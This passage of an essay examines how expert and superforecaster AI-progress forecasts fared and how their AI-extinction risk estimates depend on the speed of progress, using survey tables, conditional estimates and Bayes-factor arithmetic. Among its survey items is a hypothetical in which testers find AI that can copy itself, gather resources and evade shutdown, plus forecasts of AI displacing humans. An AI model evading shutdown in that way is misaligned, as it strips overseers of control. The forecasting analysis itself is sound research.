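The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It sensibly asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid." Karger, who helped write the report, replied to critics that its main findings had other support. That's fair, but few of the other questions dealt with the overall pace of AI. At least one superforecaster said he had answered as if the question were about probabilities, so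 the 23% probably mixes answers to two questions.

Critics also thought the slow scenario was already ambitious. A panelist who expected less progress than that still had to assign their votes to the scenarios offered, and might have taken the slow scenario as a hint about what counts as slow. For both reasons, the scenario question is poor evidence of how many people still held the slow-progress premise in 2025.

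### The same people nine months apart

A different LEAP question is better evidence, because the institute asked it twice and compared the answers of people who responded both times. Panelists estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040 by assigning probabilities to the levels of forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

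To get a person's expected level, multiply each level by its probability and add up the results. Someone who splits their probability evenly between levels 7 and 8 has an expected level of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, and Wave 8, in April and May 2026:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
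|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did. By spring 2026 they expected roughly what the experts had expected nine months earlier, and more than half of the gap between the groups had closed. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely rose from "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 to "technology of the century" in Wave 8.

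Most participants did not change their expectations much. About 15% raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, while the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The averages rose because somewhat more people moved up than down.

The comparison also starts in the summer of 2025, years after the surprises on MATH and MMLU, so it leaves out any earlier rise in forecasters' expectations. The scale measures AI's effect on society, which depends on how widely people use it as well as on what it can do. A panelist could expect much more capable AI and still give the same answer if they thought businesses would be slow to adopt it.

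### When they expected AGI

In Wave 8 the institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals on nearly all the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the superforecasters' median forecast for the year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

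In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for a system that could do four specific tasks was 2060, 14 years later than the AI experts' date. By 2026 the superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts for what looks like a harder target.

The superforecasters' date changed less than 2060 and 2047 suggest, because the 2047 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, their overall median is the year by which AGI has a 62.5% chance of having arrived if it arrives this century, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts put the 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so their 62.5% point is about 2057, seven years after their 50% point. If the superforecasters' uncertainty had a similar shape, their overall median would be in the mid-2050s, only a few years earlier than 2060.

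The 2026 superforecasters' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 also looks similar to the 74.8% chance that the 2022 superforecasters gave to Bostrom affirming by then that AGI exists. The forecasters and definitions differ, so nobody can measure the change exactly. But the typical superforecaster of 2022 didn't express a belief on that question that AGI was impossible or centuries away, so the typical superforecaster of 2026 doesn't seem to have abandoned one.

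### How the newer forecasts fared

Higher forecasts of AI progress could still be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and that experts had done somewhat better. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and he chose which forecasts to discuss, but he included his own mistakes.

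These are some of the forecasts, with Todd's outcomes:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
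| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Median expert: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution in September 2026 |

The most striking miss was on FrontierMath, where only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more by 2030. AI reached that score about four years early. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was also too low, but it was well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public, so most people missed by more than he did.

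The error on work tasks is less serious. LEAP had told panelists that AI assisted about 2% of American work hours in late 2024. The work behind that estimate was later revised, and Murphy and colleagues take 4.1% from the new version. Panelists who expected usage to double in a year therefore forecast about 4%, when usage may already have been that high. At least part of the error came from the 2% baseline the survey gave them rather than from their view of AI.

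The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, and people had solved only one of them. In August and September 2025, superforecasters, experts and the public gave AI similar chances of solving another. About a year later, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

One unlikely event doesn't show that 10% was a bad forecast. Some of the low answers also reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Forecasters who read the question strictly thought this nearly ruled out 2027 and 2030. More revealingly, many other panelists doubted that current kinds of AI could produce the necessary new ideas, and several thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. Skeptics in the 2022 tournament had made much the same argument about AGI. Todd notes that by October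 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the Navier–Stokes result was not an isolated piece of luck.

AI researchers had been further off than LEAP's experts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

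*2025 in AI predictions* lists several people who overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. Todd found that leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes a very rapid path to AGI, was also somewhat too fast overall, although it underestimated revenue.

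Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees there have been none. A skeptic could reasonably say that the missed forecasts were about what AI can do, and that their view of how slowly it changes the world has held up well so far. AI revenue is hard to reconcile with that position, though, because it depends on people finding uses they will pay for.

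### A group that came close

A survey for 2025 produced more accurate forecasts. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of that year, and Epoch AI helped analyze them. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 1 matches human experts, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, expecting 88% when the best model reached 80.9%. They underestimated progress on two other benchmarks, by 20 points on cybersecurity and by nearly 13 on using a computer.

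These respondents were far from typical. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If the LEAP panel's forecasts were low because progress was unpredictable, this group's forecasts should have been just as far off. In August 2025, Todd forecast for LEAP that the FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. He considered that more bullish than most, but it was lower than the AI Digest group's forecast for the end of 2025.

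The AI Digest group, however, had the advantage of forecasting only one year ahead, and OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Those who knew that had already seen most of the year's surprise when they answered. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate (though this could be chance) than those who expected it sooner, so the group's success doesn't prove that the people expecting AGI soonest understood AI best.

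Even this group badly underestimated revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that a correct one would have raised a typical optimistic forecast to only about $19 billion.

### The slowdown that forecasters still expected

By spring 2026, LEAP's panelists expected more from AI than they had in 2025, but they also expected its progress to slow soon. The clearest evidence is their forecasts of a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time.

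When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If those dates mean the middle of the year, the forecasts imply a large slowdown, with later doublings taking nearly three years each for the experts and about 15 months each for the superforecasters. These figures combine medians from separate questions, so no single panelist necessarily held this exact view.

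The recent trend had been much faster. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons had doubled roughly every three and a half months during 2025. That figure is for tasks that models complete half the time, so the 80% horizon may not follow exactly the same trend. If it did, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2026. The forecaster followed AI closely but was still surprised by several new models in a row.

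Expecting a fast trend to slow is often sensible, and Todd did it too. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also added points to benchmark scores when he should have multiplied them. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same rate of growth would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

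Eight-hour tasks may still take until 2028 or 2030. But on 8 May 2026, before Wave 8 had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The model had already achieved most of the gain the panel expected for the whole year. Todd had forecast six hours by December, and in October he thought the forecast was on track.

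## How much risk estimates depended on the speed of progress

People can indicate how much their estimate of extinction risk depends on slow progress by giving a conditional estimate, which is the probability of an outcome if something else happens first. If a skeptic puts extinction at 0.3% but would put it at 20% if AGI arrived soon, the low estimate depends heavily on slow progress. A skeptic who would raise it only to 0.4% has mainly other reasons for the low estimate. The institute that ran the 2022 tournament has collected conditional estimates several times, with different people, conditions and outcomes.

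### Extinction if AGI arrives by 2070

The tournament had no question of this kind, but the survey that followed it did. The institute told participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. It also asked them to assume instead a year of explosive economic growth, above 15%, by 2070. These are the medians:

| Supposition | Extinction by | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 domain experts |
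|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

The top row comes from the tournament. Its superforecaster figure is below the 0.38% in the main results because it covers only superforecasters who answered the later survey.

The median superforecaster's risk estimate more than quadrupled when AGI was assumed to arrive by 2070, so the expectation that AGI would come late had kept it down. But it rose only to 1%, half of what the experts gave without that assumption, and the typical superforecaster would still count as a skeptic. Most of the disagreement also remained. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

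The superforecasters' risk estimate tripled again when the end date moved from 2100 to 2200, while the experts' estimate barely changed. Assuming AGI by 2070, the experts expected most of the danger before 2100, and the superforecasters expected most of it afterwards. The superforecasters seem to have thought that even a world with AGI would become dangerous slowly.

The comparison is rough, partly because the wording changed. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the survey asked only about "human extinction", so anyone who included the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic would have given a higher number without thinking AI any more dangerous. "By 2070" is also a broad condition that covers AGI in 2030 as well as AGI in 2069. A superforecaster who pictured the later date was assuming only 31 years of exposure before 2100. Nobody asked for an estimate conditional on AGI in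 2030, which could be well above 1%.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more thorough attempt the institute made in April and May 2023. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 22 people. Eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

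Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median estimate that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group. As in the tournament, the difficulty of killing the last few survivors therefore explains only some of the gap in the catastrophe estimates.

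Little of the change in estimates came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the stalemate well. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's case well. When asked for the other side's best arguments, several skeptics said that AI had been advancing faster than people had predicted. They could explain why someone might find the early surprises alarming, but still gave risk estimates around 0.1%.

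### How they looked for cruxes

In this project, a crux was a question that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answer would change someone's estimate for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, staff turned roughly 11 of the best into forecasting questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. Four topics got about an hour each, including one on economic growth with a deadline of 2070.

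For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it happened. Their estimate if it didn't happen follows from the rule that the two cases must average out to their overall estimate:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event).

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, the probability of the event at 35%, and the probability of catastrophe if the event happens at 28%. The probability that both happen is then 0.35 × 28% = 9.8%. The remaining 10.2 percentage points must come from the 65% of cases in which the event doesn't happen, so the probability of catastrophe in those cases is 10.2% / 0.65 = 15.7%.

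Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a person's estimate on average, giving more weight to likely answers. They measured changes on a logarithmic scale because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

This ranking is based on expected change, which is always small for skeptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a 20% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, because that case alone would contribute 0.2%, twice the whole estimate. But skeptics can still revise their estimates a lot if something they thought very unlikely happens, so the conditional estimates are more useful than the ranking for judging how they should respond to surprises.

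### What would have moved the skeptics

The table gives the skeptics' median probability for some of the events, followed by each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if the event happened by 2030 and if it didn't. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance of it | Skeptics: if yes | Skeptics: if no | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no |
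|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 25% | 16% |
| AI solves one of several famous math problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 23.8% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 26% | 21% |
| AI controls a robot that assembles a detailed model car | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software better at writing AI | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% | 30% | 20.7% |
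| Computing needed for a leading benchmark score falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 32% | 23.1% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
| AI causes two major disasters, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 17% | 23.4% |

Signs that AI was becoming more capable had little effect on the median skeptic's risk estimate. An AI that could write long programs without bugs, which most skeptics already expected, made no difference, and one that improved AI software on its own initiative only doubled the estimate. Evidence that AI was becoming dangerous multiplied it by ten or more. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

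These answers do reflect the skeptics' premise that progress would be slow. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic's estimate would halve to 0.05%. Many skeptics thought AI would eventually become very powerful, and a slowdown would make them more confident that this would happen after 2100. A year of explosive economic growth by 2070 would raise the median from 0.10% to 0.50%. These changes are proportionally large, but none of the suppositions about speed brought the median skeptic's estimate close to the concerned group's 20%.

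The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. In the median pairing, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9% started 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer could be expected to narrow that gap only to about 21.5 points. Most of that narrowing comes from the chance that testers don't find these abilities and the concerned participant lowers their estimate. If testers did find them, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise more than the skeptic's.

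On average, the most informative question for the skeptics was whether, by 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. The median skeptic would move to 1% if so and to 0.02% if not. The concerned group's most informative question by 2030 was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Both questions are about other people's estimates rather than directly about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable for one person, but if most superforecasters are waiting for others to change their estimates, the group could respond to new evidence more slowly than its members individually think it should.

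### Cruxes that AI has met

The question about famous math problems covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list and the remaining Millennium Prize problems. A panel at Open Philanthropy had to judge that AI had produced the key pieces of a solution. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution fits that description and came more than three years before the deadline. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025, LEAP's median expert gave only a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

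The skeptics had given a result like the Navier–Stokes one a 20% chance, and the concerned group had given it 10%. The median skeptic had put the risk from AI at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, so by the skeptics' own account it should hardly affect their estimates. The concerned group had said it would make them slightly less worried. People who cite the Navier–Stokes result as proof that the skeptics should be alarmed are therefore using a standard that neither side accepted in 2023.

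AI is also close to meeting the forecasting crux. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equaled or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. To meet the crux, AI must clearly beat the median of ten superforecasters on 100 set questions in a 2030 contest. That would double the median skeptic's estimate to 0.20%.

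### Powerful soon, in charge much later

The skeptics and the concerned group gave similar odds that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. But when the institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

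Rosenberg and colleagues called three skeptics to ask about the gap of more than three centuries between very capable AI and AI in charge. One possible explanation is that some important tasks might go on needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots, which AI would need for power over the physical world, might lag far behind software. AI might run out of useful training data. People might also not use powerful AI widely, either by choice or because it is too expensive. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of this by 2100 was about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

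These skeptics expected most of the delay to come from AI's rise to power, which the 2022 benchmarks did not measure. A high score on MATH is evidence of how well AI reasons, which the skeptics already expected to improve a great deal, but it is little evidence about robots or who controls the electricity supply. The skeptics' position is coherent but hard to test, because a forecaster who is reassured by expecting a long delay after AI becomes powerful may not learn that the delay is short until it is nearly over.

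Participants also gave probabilities for a wider group of bad outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

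The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over a thousand years the groups nearly agreed, at 30% and 40%. Timing clearly mattered for this wider set of outcomes. It may have mattered less for extinction, because the wider set includes misery and partial population loss, and the skeptics had other reasons to think extinction unlikely. They saw no strong reason for an AI to develop goals that required killing everyone, and they trusted people to respond to warning signs. They also didn't find their own numbers reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

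### The 2026 survey

Three years later the institute put a similar question to a much larger group. In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked panelists for the chance of an AI catastrophe if progress to 2030 was slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, or rapid, producing AI at least as good as the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for experts:

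| AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert's risk estimate for the century differs fivefold depending on the speed of progress over the next few years. Estimates of other harms seem less sensitive to speed. The same experts expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion, about 50% more, after rapid progress. The typical expert also attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress.

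Panelists on both sides explained the increase in much the same way, saying that faster progress leaves society and government less time to adapt. This supports the suspicion that trust in regulators also depends partly on slow progress. Some panelists still doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

These are experts' answers, and they cannot stand in for those of the superforecasters, whose 2022 forecasts were furthest off. The superforecasters on the panel gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, above the experts' 62%. That threshold, however, is far below an event that kills 800 million people.

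The fivefold increase also compares two extreme scenarios. Someone who gives some weight to each already has an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, so learning that progress will be rapid would raise it less than fivefold. Assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, which is still lower than the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave without assuming any particular speed. Estimates therefore seem to depend at least as much on who answered as on the speed of progress.

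### A condition that was already true

In the institute's study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), forecasters estimated how much more likely a disaster would become if large language models reached a specific ability, which the models had already reached.

This removes a common excuse for ignoring conditional estimates, which is that the condition may never be met. A forecaster who said the risk would be higher if models had the ability, and then learned that they did, could either adopt the higher figure or explain what was wrong with the earlier answer. It is also easier to agree on whether models passed a specific test than on whether there was "rapid progress". But the study was about biological disasters, and a forecaster can think AI makes those more likely without expecting it to wipe out humanity.

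### How far to trust the answers

The 2023 medians come from 11 or fewer people on each side, so one participant's answer can determine the group's median. The skeptics' final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a range too wide for any single number to represent well.

Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. People answered nearly the same METR question in a ten-minute version and a one-hour version. The median skeptic's estimate if testers found the dangerous abilities was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one. Depending on the version, the finding would roughly double the skeptics' estimate or multiply it by ten. The concerned group was no more consistent, and its median estimate if AI caused two escalating disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's.

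When people imagine AGI by 2070 or rapid progress by 2030, they usually also imagine what governments did, who controls the AI and whether it has caused trouble yet. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants answered this way, estimating the risk in the whole scenario they imagined. Such answers don't isolate the effect of speed. On the question about explosive growth, ten of the 22 participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four saw no difference. Some took the growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others reasoned that people must have kept AI under control to profit from it so much.

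Expectations also affect how people picture a hypothetical event. A skeptic asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown may picture a trivial case that only technically counts, while a worried participant may picture an AI fighting off a government. Their conditional estimates could differ widely even if both would react the same way to the same real event.

The project asked about one event at a time, but since 2022 AI has surprised forecasters in mathematics, programming, revenue and forecasting itself. Nobody asked the skeptics what they would think if several such surprises came together. Adding up their separate answers could overstate the combined effect, because the events overlap, or could understate it, if a run of surprises would make someone doubt their whole picture of AI.

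Finally, people may not revise their estimates the way they predict they will. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but during the same two months, several of them lowered their estimates substantially because politicians had started paying attention to AI.

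## How large a revision the misses called for

To judge whether a forecaster revised their risk estimate enough after AI advanced faster than expected, we need to know how likely they had thought each speed of progress was and how dangerous they thought AI would be at that speed. A forecaster who raised their estimate may still not have raised it enough, and one who barely changed theirs may have been right.

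### From speed to risk

Suppose AI progress can be slow, moderate or rapid. The total risk is then

R = P(slow) × R(slow) + P(moderate) × R(moderate) + P(rapid) × R(rapid),

where P(slow) is the probability of slow progress and R(slow) is the chance of disaster if progress is slow. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the three conditional estimates.

News about the speed of progress changes the weights. If it changes nothing else, the new total is still an average of the same three numbers, and it can't be higher than the highest or lower than the lowest. Shifting belief between speeds can therefore multiply the risk by at most

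highest conditional estimate / lowest conditional estimate.

A forecaster reaches that limit only by starting out certain of the safest speed and ending up certain of the most dangerous one. Anyone who gave the most dangerous speed some chance at the start has already counted part of its risk, so their estimate has less room to rise.

The median estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from LEAP's experts make a convenient example. They put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress to 2030 and at 10% after rapid progress. Leave out moderate progress for now, and take someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance. Their total risk is

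0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

If recent events persuade them to give rapid progress a 30% chance, it becomes

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

They now think rapid progress is three times as likely as before, but their risk estimate has risen by only a little over half.

Switching completely from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress would multiply the risk estimate by five, raising the superforecasters' 0.38% to 1.9%. That is above the skeptics' 1% line but below the 3% that the AI experts gave in the same tournament. Even 1.9% is a high upper limit if the factor of five is right, because the typical superforecaster of 2022 was not certain of slow progress. The factor may not apply to the superforecasters, since it comes from experts' estimates of catastrophe and the 0.38% is an estimate of extinction. But arguing that the benchmark results should have raised the superforecasters'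 estimate to 10% or 20% would require either a much larger factor or a reason other than the speed of progress.

Including moderate progress again usually makes the revision smaller. In the example above, moving 20 percentage points of belief from slow to rapid progress added 1.6 points of risk. If moderate progress carried a 5% risk, a number chosen only for illustration, moving the same 20 points from moderate to rapid would add 1 point. This matters because many people probably start out expecting moderate progress. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert's answers leave 49% for moderate progress, but those answers were forecasts of how the panel would vote, so they would make poor weights.

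The bound also assumes that the conditional estimates stay the same. Someone might reasonably lower their estimate of the risk under rapid progress after years of fast progress without a disaster, or raise it after an AI evaded shutdown. Those events would be evidence about danger, whereas a high score on MATH is mainly evidence about how fast AI is progressing.

### A check with the superforecasters' own numbers

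The survey that followed the 2022 tournament allows a rough calculation that doesn't borrow from LEAP's experts. The superforecasters' median risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% on the supposition that AGI arrives by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. The risk without AGI by 2070, x, then follows:

0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × x, so x ≈ 0.11%.

On these figures, AGI by 2070 makes extinction about nine times as likely, compared with five times in LEAP. But the superforecaster's total estimate can't go above 1%, even if they become certain that AGI is coming.

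The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that LEAP's superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it did. That suggests a chance of roughly 60% by 2070. A superforecaster from 2022 who moved from 13% to 60%, and kept the same conditional estimates, would end up at

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%.

Their estimate would nearly triple, and they would still count as a skeptic.

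This calculation works only because 13% is so low. The superforecasters' answers about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists imply about a 42% chance by 2070, if we draw a straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2100. At 42%, the futures with AGI would alone contribute 0.42% of risk, nearly twice the 0.225% total, and no value of x could balance the equation. So 0.64% is only one plausible answer. The calculation also doesn't capture a shift from expecting AGI in the 2060s to expecting it around 2030, since both dates fall before 2070.

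### How strongly the results favored faster progress

So far the new weights have been assumptions. To work out how far the benchmark results should have moved them, we need a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one view than under another. It turns old odds into new ones:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor.

Let the two views be the domain experts' and the superforecasters' expectations of AI progress in 2022, and let the evidence be the results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios of the two groups' probabilities, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute:

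(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65.

That would be strong enough evidence to move someone from thinking the superforecasters' view nine times as likely as the experts' to thinking the experts' view about seven times as likely as the superforecasters'.

But the outcomes of these questions are correlated. Suppose a superforecaster who gave the MMLU result 7.2% had first learned how well AI would do on MATH. They might then have given the MMLU result 40%, and an expert might have gone from 25% to 60%. The ratio for MMLU would fall from 3.5 to 1.5, because both would already have learned most of what they needed from the MATH result. The correct Bayes factor is the product of conditional ratios like the 1.5, but the tournament's organizers didn't collect the probabilities needed to calculate them.

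At the other extreme, the four questions might in effect be one question asked four times. The ratios would then be four rough measurements of the same thing, and we should average them instead of multiplying them. Their geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is about 2.8, which is weak evidence, comparable to one mildly surprising result.

The right figure is probably much nearer to 2.8 than to 65. Epoch AI noted that scores on five other benchmarks tend to be correlated across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. The same is probably true of the tournament's benchmarks.

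The table shows how different Bayes factors would change the estimates of the person in the LEAP example, who initially put the chance of rapid progress at 10% and the total risk at 2.8%. The middle row counts the four results as evidence equal to two independent results of average strength.

| The four results count as | Bayes factor | New chance of rapid progress | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 2.8 | 24% | 3.9% |
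| Two independent questions | 8 | 47% | 5.8% |
| Four independent questions | 65 | 88% | 9.0% |

The risk rises by a factor of between 1.4 and 3.2. Even these figures are probably too high, because the table equates the experts' 2022 view with LEAP's rapid scenario, in which AI matches the best humans at both physical and mental tasks by 2030. The experts were forecasting test scores in 2022, so a reader could accept that they understood language models better than the superforecasters did and still doubt that robots will match the best plumbers by 2030.

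For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* gives a rough example of a question a skeptic would find unusually informative. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% gives some event a 20% chance, and would raise their risk estimate to 3.37% if it happened or lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. At least half of the participants had a question that was roughly as informative or more so. A single result could therefore more than triple a skeptic's estimate, but the skeptics' most informative questions tended to concern lethal technologies and AI seeking power, not test scores.

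### Why the groups are only stand-ins

A Bayes factor should compare views of how AI works, such as "bigger models will keep getting better" and "bigger models are about to stop improving". The factors of 65 and 2.8 instead compare groups of people, and a group has no single view. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between LEAP's experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, so even one person's forecast usually mixes several views.

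The mixing can hide how strong the evidence is. Imagine that everyone is weighing the same two views. On the fast view, the MMLU result had a 50% chance, and on the slow view it had a 2.5% chance. A superforecaster who gives the fast view 10% will forecast

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 2.5% ≈ 7.2%,

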